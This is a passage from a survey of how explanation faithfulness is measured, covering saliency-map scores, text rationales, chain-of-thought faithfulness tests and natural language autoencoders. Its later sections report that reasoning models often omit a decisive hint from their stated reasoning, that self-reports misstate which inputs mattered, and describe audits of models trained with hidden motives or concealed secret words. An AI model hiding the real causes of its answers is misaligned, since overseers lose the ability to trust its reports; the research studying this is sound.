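- **Average gain:** the rise in confidence as a share of the largest possible rise, $\max(0, o - p)/(1 - p)$. Higher is better.

In 2021, Poppi and colleagues designed a map called Fake-CAM to expose the weakness of the older scores. It gives full importance to every pixel except one in the corner, so it contains no information about what the classifier used. Darkening a picture with this map leaves it practically unchanged, so the average drop is close to zero, which is an excellent score. Confidence also rises very slightly in many pictures, and each rise counts as a full success for average increase.

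Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, prefer average gain because it detects Fake-CAM. A rise in confidence from 0.9000 to 0.9001 gives a gain of only 0.001. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues no longer report average drop or average increase.

Average gain, however, separates good maps from useless ones only if the picture contains something that lowers the model's confidence in its answer. In the invented car and road classifier, hiding either half of the picture lowers the confidence. No map can raise it by darkening part of the picture, so the correct map gets a gain of zero, about the same as Fake-CAM.

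### Randomising the network's weights

One check changes the network instead of damaging the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and Petsiuk and Jain's team ran it on their detector maps. Their argument was that a network's weights contain everything it learned in training. If a method produces the same map after someone replaces those weights with random numbers, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

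"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a randomised network's map for a sensible explanation.

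A second check used networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for such a network, as if the digit's shape had been the reason for the label.

A method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, at least on pictures like those tested. Passing proves much less, because a program that used the weights only to generate random dots would also pass.

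Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the failures may come from the test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should rely on it and a random network may respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can then match even if the method is sensitive to the network.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the incomplete ones. In another, they placed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the untrained one. It passes by this standard, and so does the plain gradient map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that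 the check may be too weak to separate the methods in use.

Their reply shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the network, but not that it is useful on an ordinary photograph of one object, where a user would still get the same map from a trained network and a random one. Their evidence is also mostly a few example maps. In Yang and Kim's benchmark, whose pictures contained both an object and a scene, Guided Backpropagation barely distinguished a network that needed the object from one that didn't. The original verdict on the method therefore looks roughly right, but it needs support from tasks with more than one thing in the picture.

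### Faithfulness as three choices

Much of this work treats the disagreement among scores as a measurement problem that a better filling or formula would solve. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that scores disagree in large part because an importance map doesn't come with a definite claim about the model, so different scores test different claims.

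They write the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega)\,],$$

which combines three choices by the evaluator:

- **The comparisons, $\nu$:** which altered inputs to compare with the original. In a deletion test, these are the copies with more and more of the top pixels removed.
- **The assessment, $\ell$:** what counts as a good response from the model in one comparison, such as a large fall in confidence.
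- **The aggregation, $\mathcal{A}$:** how to combine the assessments into one number. Most scores take an average, and some take a correlation.

They rewrote eight existing scores in this form without changing how each one ranks any pair of explanations. The scores fall into three families. The first measures whether importance values match the size of the changes in the model's output, the second whether the output changes when the highlighted features do, and the third whether the highlighted features alone are enough to support the answer.

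These can differ widely, as a small example shows. A model has four features and gives an input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin's team compare three explanations using one measure from each family. *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the explanation's importance values are used to predict those four drops. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's score falls after removing the explanation's top two features. *Sufficiency* is how much it falls after keeping only those two.

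| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first exactly predicts how much the score drops when any single feature is removed, but features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so they are a poor choice for anyone who wants a set of features that supports the answer on its own. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most, although removing either one alone has little effect. The model is fully known and all nine numbers are correct, so measurement error does not explain why the tests favor different explanations.

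The example proves that reversals are possible, but they require features that interact strongly, and the example doesn't show that they are common. In the car and road classifier, hiding the road lowers confidence more than hiding the car does, and the road alone supports the answer better than the car alone, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rank the road higher.

### What to tell a rejected applicant

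Shanklin and colleagues test their account on credit decisions. United States law requires lenders who reject an applicant to state the principal reasons, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure takes the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference applicant, divides it among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

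Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice listing the two largest reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

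One purpose of these notices is to help people find errors and improve their applications, which counts against splitting the joint effect. Shanklin's team still don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone, because if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one changes nothing and the ranking would name neither. They do think the notices' purpose partly settles the choice of reference applicant. It should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

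### Which disagreements are acceptable

If Shanklin and colleagues are right, we can still demand faithful explanations when scores conflict, but we should say which question a map answers correctly when we call it "faithful". A radiologist might want to know whether a classifier would still answer "malignant" without a certain spot, which calls for a test that removes the spot. To learn whether the spot alone would have been enough, the radiologist needs a test that keeps it and removes the rest. Both questions have answers, and a map can be right about one and wrong about the other.

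The same defence doesn't apply to the pointing game. Shanklin's team require every assessment to depend on the model's score for the original or the altered input. The pointing game doesn't use that score, so it doesn't test a claim about the model, whichever comparisons are chosen.

Stating the claim doesn't excuse a bad measurement, however. Shanklin's team leave open whether the choice of filling is part of the claim or part of the measurement, and the answer seems to vary. Filling with zeros and filling with noise measure different things about a linear model, and an evaluator may want either. But nobody wants to know how a breast MRI classifier reacts to intensities that no scan contains, so the scores with black filling are poor measurements. So are scores from a test that a blurred photograph or Fake-CAM can do well on. Evaluators can catch many such problems by including a random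 order and a map made without the model, and by repeating the test with several fillings. They should also settle these choices before seeing the results, since Picard's team point out that someone could pick the filling that favours a particular method.

None of these precautions shows that a test ranks maps correctly. Tomsett's team thought this could not be shown without pictures for which the right map is known, and their early attempts to make such pictures worked only with very simple models. The altered bird photographs from Zhou and colleagues now offer a way to check. Their networks could reach high accuracy only by using a planted feature such as a watermark, so researchers could give a deletion test one map that marks the watermark and another that marks the bird. If the test scores the bird map higher, it is measuring something other than what the network used.

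## Whether localisation and faithfulness scores agree

If the pointing game and the deletion test ranked explanation methods in the same order, the choice between the two tests would matter much less. Someone choosing between Grad-CAM and RISE would pick the same method with either test, even if the reasoning behind one of the tests was wrong.

Petsiuk and colleagues report both localisation and faithfulness scores in the RISE paper, but only RISE itself has both, so the paper can't show whether the two kinds of score rank methods the same way. They ran deletion and insertion on ImageNet and the pointing game on VOC and COCO. Grad-CAM and LIME have no pointing scores in the paper, and CAM and Excitation Backprop have no deletion scores. RISE led on deletion and insertion, but on VOC with ResNet50 its pointing score of 88.9% was behind CAM (90.6%) and contrastive Excitation Backprop (89.2%).

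### Nine methods on twelve networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They ran nine attribution methods on 12 classifiers and scored the maps for 2,000 ImageNet photographs on four measures: the pointing game, insertion, deletion, and whether a box drawn from the map had an IoU above 0.5 with the human box. They left out photographs in which the object's box covered more than half the picture.

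These are the rank correlations between the scores. The signs for deletion are reversed here, so that a positive number always means that two scores prefer the same maps:

| | Box overlap | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Box overlap | | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Insertion | | | −0.86 |

The results suggest that a map's pointing score barely predicts how it will do on insertion or deletion. But the −0.86 correlation between insertion and deletion is a reason to be suspicious of these results. Both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness, yet maps that did well on insertion usually did badly on deletion.

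The likely cause is the networks' confidence. Five of the 12 networks were trained only on adversarial pictures and were much less confident than ordinary networks. If a network starts with low confidence, the area under its curve is small whatever the map looks like, and a small area is a good score on deletion but a bad one on insertion. Across networks, average confidence correlated at 0.88 with average deletion area. For one photograph of a pay phone, an ordinary and an adversarially trained GoogLeNet produced similar maps, yet one map scored better on deletion and the other on insertion.

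Much of the variation in these scores therefore does not come from the maps. This variation would push the correlations with the pointing game towards zero even if the tests agreed within every network. The pointing game also scores each map only as a hit or a miss, which limits how high the correlations can be. So the correlations of 0.18 and 0.10 are weak evidence that the two kinds of test disagree about explanations.

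The scores agree better when averaged for each method. Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three of eight methods on all four scores. Averaging for each network does not improve agreement. AlexNet had the best deletion scores of the five network designs but the worst localisation scores. It also had the lowest average confidence, and Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using insertion and deletion to compare networks whose confidence differs.

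### Large objects and small tumours

Comparing methods on a single network avoids the problem with confidence. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did this with ten versions of class activation mapping, once on a classifier for VOC 2012 photographs and once on a classifier for brain tumours in MRI scans. They don't report correlations between the scores, but ranking the methods by the averages in their tables gives the following:

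| Agreement of the pointing game with | VOC photographs | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Deletion | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| IoU | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The pointing game and the perturbation tests rank the methods almost identically on photographs. They agree less on brain scans, and much of that agreement comes from two methods that did badly on every test. Without those two, the correlations on scans fall to 0.48 for insertion and −0.10 for deletion, but stay at 0.90 or above on photographs. These numbers are rough, because the team ran the perturbation tests on only 180 pictures from each dataset and several methods had nearly equal scores.

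The difference is consistent with the findings on context. The annotated objects cover 44% of a VOC photograph on average, so a classifier's strongest evidence usually lies inside the box. The tumours cover about 3% of a scan, so more of the evidence can lie outside them. The perturbation tests may also be less reliable on scans, and the correlations don't distinguish between these two explanations.

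The last row of the table is surprising because, on photographs, the pointing game agreed much better with insertion and deletion than with IoU, which is also a localisation score. On scans, insertion agreed with the pointing game (0.73) about as well as with deletion (0.72). So the scores don't divide neatly into localisation and faithfulness groups whose members agree with each other. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, likewise found that, with black filling, no two faithfulness scores correlated significantly on all the models and datasets they tested.

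One of the conflicts on brain scans arose between two versions of the same method on a single network. Adding a finer layer to the map raised the pointing score from 25.8% to 43.3%, but insertion barely changed (0.845 to 0.847) and deletion got worse (0.453 to 0.510). Shahbodaghkhan's team suggest that deletion guided by a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages a scan less than removing one solid patch, but they didn't test this. On ImageNet, sharper maps tended to have better deletion scores, so the explanation would have to be specific to scans, as they believe it is.

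In the same study, Layer-CAM came second in the pointing game on brain scans, with 30.7%. But its maps kept a correlation of 0.92 with the originals after the researchers randomised the final classifying layer, so we can learn little about the classifier from the high pointing score.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, replaced the square masks in RISE with irregular polygons and found that localisation and faithfulness scores partially agreed. On ImageNet, the new masks modestly improved insertion and deletion scores in every configuration, but they improved the pointing score only when the masked pieces were large.

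Before Shen, *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) also tested human attention maps for faithfulness. It reports that they were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps for image classifiers but highly faithful for object detectors, and suggests that the detectors may pick out information much as people do. If so, agreement with people is a better guide to faithfulness for some models than for others, and finding out which requires running the faithfulness test.

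### Boxes, outlines and points

The pointing game and IoU agree poorly on VOC partly because of the annotation. When a box covers nearly half the picture, a diffuse map overlaps it better than a concentrated one. The fused maps of Shahbodaghkhan's team had the highest pointing score, 94.7%, but an IoU of only 26.1%. Grad-CAM++ had a lower pointing score of 88.2% but a higher IoU of 42.8%. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the picture, the fused maps had the highest IoU.

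Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, studied such effects systematically. They derived three other annotations from one outline of each object: its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They scored maps against all four annotations and computed each score in two ways, with a "soft" version that uses the map's values and a "hard" version that, for most scores, keeps only the pixels above a threshold.

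The two versions often ranked the combinations of method and annotation differently. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.67 for drawn two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for three-dimensional shapes and for brain MRI, and −0.17 for chest scans of patients with COVID-19. On the chest scans, switching from soft to hard scores also changed the best-suited annotation for three of the four methods. These results show that the problem exists, but four methods are too few to establish how common it is.

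Grad-CAM produces compact blobs, so it makes sense that it did well when the team measured overlap with boxes. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine edges, and it often did best when measured against boundaries. A benchmark that has only boxes may therefore favour Grad-CAM for the shape of its maps, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

Karagoz and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, so their results can't show which annotation comes closest to it. The results imply, however, that any correlation between localisation and faithfulness depends on how the target was drawn. This matters for benchmarks that combine several kinds of annotation, such as *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which collects eight datasets. For some, people marked the evidence for the label. For pictures of pets, the benchmark uses the animal's outline as a stand-in for that evidence,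 and for X-rays of luggage it uses boxes. It reports insertion separately from the pointing game and IoU, so readers can at least see where the scores differ.

### Two tumours of similar size

The brain scans also show how a low localisation score can have different causes within one dataset. Shahbodaghkhan's team tested 859 slices with three types of tumour. Their classifier was 97.9% accurate on its test scans, and it recognised all three types well. These are the results by type:

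| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the picture | 3.9% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Cells covered in the coarsest layer | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Pointing game, Grad-CAM | 9.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |
| Pointing game, single-layer map | 14.6% | 53.4% | 7.3% |
| Pointing game, fused map | 23.6% | 75.1% | 27.7% |

Pituitary tumours are hard to hit because the map's resolution is low. The network's last and coarsest layer has a grid of only 8 by 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour is smaller than one cell. When software enlarges the map to the size of the picture, the peak falls at the centre of a cell, so a tumour that lies between centres can't contain it, however accurate the map is. The team estimate that a target needs to cover about four cells before the coarsest layer is enough. On VOC, adding a finer layer stopped increasing the share of the map's mass on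 the object once objects covered between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, which is close to that estimate.

An experiment supports this part of the explanation. When the team added a layer with a 30 by 30 grid, on which the average pituitary tumour covered 12.7 cells, the pointing score rose from 7.3% to 27.7% with the same classifier. The fused map still missed 72% of these tumours, perhaps partly because the coarse layer made up half of it. The classifier may also have used the anatomy around the tumour, since the tumour type can be predicted without the tumour in another collection of brain scans.

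The fused map hit meningiomas three times as often as gliomas. Resolution can't explain this gap, because the two tumour types cover a similar number of cells. The share of mass inside the tumour, relative to what a uniform map would give, was also higher for meningiomas, at 4.2 times in the median slice compared with 1.7 times for gliomas.

Shahbodaghkhan's team suggest that the classifier uses different evidence for meningiomas and gliomas. A meningioma has sharp edges, so the evidence probably lies inside the outline annotators drew. A glioma grows into the surrounding tissue, causes swelling and pushes other structures aside. If the classifier recognises gliomas by these effects, an accurate map would highlight tissue outside the outline and score badly on localisation.

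The team measured the gap but did not test this explanation. The maps could also be worse for gliomas. One test would be to erase the swollen tissue in some copies of the scans and the tumour in others, then compare how much each change lowers the "glioma" score. Insertion and deletion scores for each tumour type would also help, but the paper gives only overall averages.

### Training for consistent maps

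Akter and colleagues asked whether training that improves localisation also improves faithfulness. They trained two versions of ResNet50 on the 3,064 brain scans that Wallis and Buvat had studied. One was trained only on the labels, while the other was also trained to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping a scan, for example, would flip its map too.

Let $x_i$ be a scan, $g$ its Grad-CAM map and $T_i$ a random crop, sometimes with a flip. For each scan in a training batch, the extra penalty is

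$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two maps and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.5. The numerator compares the altered map of the original scan with the map of the altered scan. The denominator does the same for every scan in the batch. The penalty is small when a scan's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans, so the network can't satisfy it by producing the same map every time. Training added these penalties, multiplied by 0.25, to the usual classification loss. It never used the tumour outlines.

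The team divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, using networks trained on other patients. Region removal, the last test in the table, divides the scan into 70 regions and removes the most highly ranked regions first. The results are averages over the five groups, with the standard deviation between groups:

| | Labels only | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
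| Classification accuracy | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Share of mass on the tumour | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both localisation scores improved clearly. Of the faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the changes were smaller than the spread between groups. The faithfulness tests also gave conflicting results within a single tumour type. For meningiomas, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while region removal rose from 0.44 to 0.53. Akter's team conclude that better localisation shouldn't count as evidence of better faithfulness, and their results support this.

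The study used only one dataset, one network design, one explanation method and one random seed. The random crops could be as small as 8% of the scan, so some probably excluded the tumour. The study also didn't measure whether the maps became more consistent, which was the purpose of the training.

A more basic limit is that the two columns describe different classifiers. As with the guitar maps from Yang's team, the evidence the classifier uses may have changed, or only the maps may have. If the classifier came to rely more on the tumour, Grad-CAM could have been equally accurate before and after the change. Localisation would then improve while faithfulness stayed about the same, as in the table.

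A difference in confidence could also explain part of the result. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, and both would rise if the second network were more confident than the first, as in the comparison by Nourelahi's team.

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) compared two vision transformers trained to classify 200 species of birds. One had first learned to write captions, and the other had only learned to classify. The caption-trained network's maps fitted annotated parts such as beaks and wings better and put less importance on the background. Its confidence also fell faster when they removed the most important patches first, so localisation and faithfulness improved together on this test. But when they removed the least important patches first, where confidence should hold up, the other network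 did slightly better. If the caption-trained network had lower confidence overall, it would do better on the first test and worse on the second even if its maps were no more faithful.

Akter's team could edit the scans to test whether training for consistency made the network rely more on the tumour. They would replace the tumour with healthy-looking tissue and compare how far each network's score falls, as a share of its original score. If the score falls further in the network trained for consistency, that network relies more on the tumour, and the shift in its maps reflects this. If it falls equally in both, the maps shifted without a change in how much the network relies on the tumour, and the extra hits in the pointing game are misleading.

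## The same dispute over text and language models

Text classifiers can rely on unexpected evidence too. Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative has learned that reviews mentioning Pixar are usually positive. People asked to justify a positive label for "This Pixar film is wonderful" would mark "wonderful", but the classifier may depend more on "Pixar".

Explanations can also consist of text. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compares three forms of explanation for the same fact-checking example. A highlight explanation selects words from the input, much as a saliency map selects pixels. A natural language explanation gives reasons in free text. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. (A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting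 the next word or piece of a word.)

### Marked words

In research on text, the counterpart of the annotated box is the *rationale*, the set of words that people mark as the justification for a label. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, brings together seven datasets with human rationales, including film reviews and fact-checking claims. It compares the words that a model or attribution method selects, $r$, with the words that people marked, $h$. One of its scores is the token F1, which combines precision and recall:

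$$P = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{|r \cap h|}{|h|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

This is a localisation score for text, and it has the same weakness as the pointing game. ERASER therefore reports faithfulness separately, through comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two scores from the four-feature example by Shanklin's team. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label when it reads the text $x$, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without the selected words. Then

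$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose the invented review classifier gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.80 without "wonderful" and to 0.60 without "Pixar", and the other three words have no effect. The two possible one-word explanations then get these scores:

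| Selected word | Token F1 (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pixar | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

ERASER reports the scores separately, so a researcher can see that "Pixar" describes the classifier better and "wonderful" matches human judgement better, which a single combined score would not show.

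The faithfulness scores share the problems of deletion and insertion because they can test the model on inputs that aren't real reviews, such as the single word "Pixar". Words also depend on each other more than most image regions do. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" reverses the phrase's meaning. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence, and a list of important words can't show that match. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases.

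### Joined documents

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) built a text version of the pointing game that needs no human rationales. They joined sentences from documents with different labels into one hybrid document and ran a classifier on it. They then used each explanation method to pick the word that mattered most to the predicted label. The method scored a hit if that word came from a document with that label.

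If a hybrid document mixes sentences about hockey and medicine and the classifier labels it "hockey", an explanation that points to "goalie" is a hit and one that points to "dosage" is a miss. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT were among the most effective methods in these tests, although relevance propagation had done worse than plain gradients in the 2016 pointing game on photographs.

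The design resembles the Grid Pointing Game and has the same two limits. A sentence from the medical document may contain evidence for "hockey", for instance if it describes a sports injury. Also, if someone joined the Pixar review to a negative review, "Pixar" and "wonderful" would both count as hits.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A chain of thought looks like a record of how a model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether it is one by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the addition. This is a known-evidence test, because the changed answer shows that the addition mattered.

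Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current reasoning models.

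The test shows that a chain of thought can omit a decisive input, but not whether the other steps affected the answer. The model may also have learned not to mention hints, because citing a leaked hint looks worse than arguing from the question.

### What models state, what they do and what people marked

A study from September 2026 asks models directly which input they relied on. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model received a film's plot summary and poster and named its genres. The procedure was as follows:

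1. Give the model both inputs. Ask for its answer, and for the answers it would have given from the summary alone and from the poster alone.
2. Run the model again with only the summary, and again with only the poster.
3. Record which inputs reproduce the joint answer, first according to the model's statement and then according to the actual runs.

These are the results for films, pooled over the ten models:

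| Which single input gives the same answer? | Stated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither one | 14.3% | 38.0% |

The models' statements overstated the influence of the summary and understated the influence of the two inputs combined. In more than a third of cases, neither input alone led to the same genres, but the statements reflected this only 14.3% of the time.

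The team also gave each model one input and asked what it would answer if it had the other as well. Two of the other tasks were mathematical, and their text and image carried the same information. The fourth used questions about driving scenes, with six camera views split into two sets of three. These are the median shares of answers that changed:

| Task | Change that models predicted | Change when the input was restored |
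|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Largest flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Part of the gap for films comes from the scoring rule, which counts any difference in the list of genres as a change. Under a looser rule, 62.9% of answers still changed. The prompt also told models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the team removed that cue for two models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of the 64 combinations of model, task, input and wording that the team tried.

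People had marked which camera view supports each driving answer, so Javadov's team could also compare the answers with human annotation. The annotation was relevant to the models' behaviour, since their accuracy was a median of 27.9 percentage points higher with the set that contained the marked view than with the other set.

When a model stated that one set was decisive, it was the annotated set 97.3% of the time. When one set was decisive in the actual runs, it was the annotated set only 86.9% of the time. The models' statements therefore matched the annotation more often than their behaviour did. A model can correctly report that the front camera shows the pedestrian even if it would have given the same answer without that camera, so a nearly perfect score against the annotation would not show that the statements describe the models' behaviour. The comparison covers only 55 questions,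 so it is more useful as an example of the problem than as an estimate of its size.

These tests show whether a model's statements match its behaviour, not how it computes its answer. Most of the runs had step-by-step reasoning switched off, but the main findings held when it was turned on for two small models. Self-reports can still be informative. Javadov and colleagues cite Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that models' explanations help an observer predict the models' behaviour on related inputs.

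### Turning internal states into sentences

If a model's own account can leave out the cause of an answer, researchers may prefer to look inside the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers at every word, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to translate activations into English. The method uses two further language models:

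- The *verbaliser* receives an activation $h$ and writes a short description $z$ of it.
- The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the pair for a small average error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The team reports the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

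where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Their systems for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require readable English. The team got readable descriptions by first training the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising it for drifting far from their style.

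An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

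Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". It also reports a test on a model trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor that had the method's descriptions but not the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without the descriptions. This tests whether the descriptions are useful, and the gain is large in relative terms, though the auditor still usually failed.

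Many of the details in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, found that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the text's theme were accurate, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any hypothesis by other means.

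### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score tests the wrong thing. They imagine a two-part description of a state. The first part, that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", *identifies* the state, which may be enough for reconstruction. The second part, that the model is deciding to soften bad news, *characterises* the state by giving its role in the model's computation.

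If we replace the second part with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as far as the new wording changes the reconstructed activation. If the reconstruction stays the same, the false description scores as well as the true one. A good score therefore shows that a description contains enough information to reconstruct the state, but not that it is right about what the state does.

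They prefer to test an explanation by intervening in the model's computation. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is evidence that the Texas feature contributed to the original answer.

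The argument is correct about the score, and an experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports it. The experimenters trained two systems for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false descriptions. The second reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, against 0.70 for the first, although a judging model rated only 0.7% of its claims true. The judge rated only 7.6% of the first system's claims true. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may supply much of what the reconstructor needs. The experiment covered only claims about the text, because nobody had a list of true claims about the model's reasoning.

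*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related gap in the training, which compares each reconstruction with a single target activation and does not reward a description for ruling out a rival account of that activation.

The descriptions do contain information from inside the model, though, and don't merely paraphrase the text it is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models trained to conceal a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship". Models with different secrets read the same prompt, so the prompt could not reveal the word. The descriptions stated the right word at 14% to 27% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recovered the secret word from most such models, by describing how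 their activations differed from those of the original model. These results are good evidence that descriptions can identify the secret word, but they don't show that a description is right about what the model does with it.

The best answer to the objection is in Fraser-Taliente's paper itself. The team didn't rely on the score but checked each case study by another method, and one of their edits changed a claim about the model's reasons. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but contained a hidden rule that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had only replaced the idea of a reward with that of a penalty. The behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's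 public interface.

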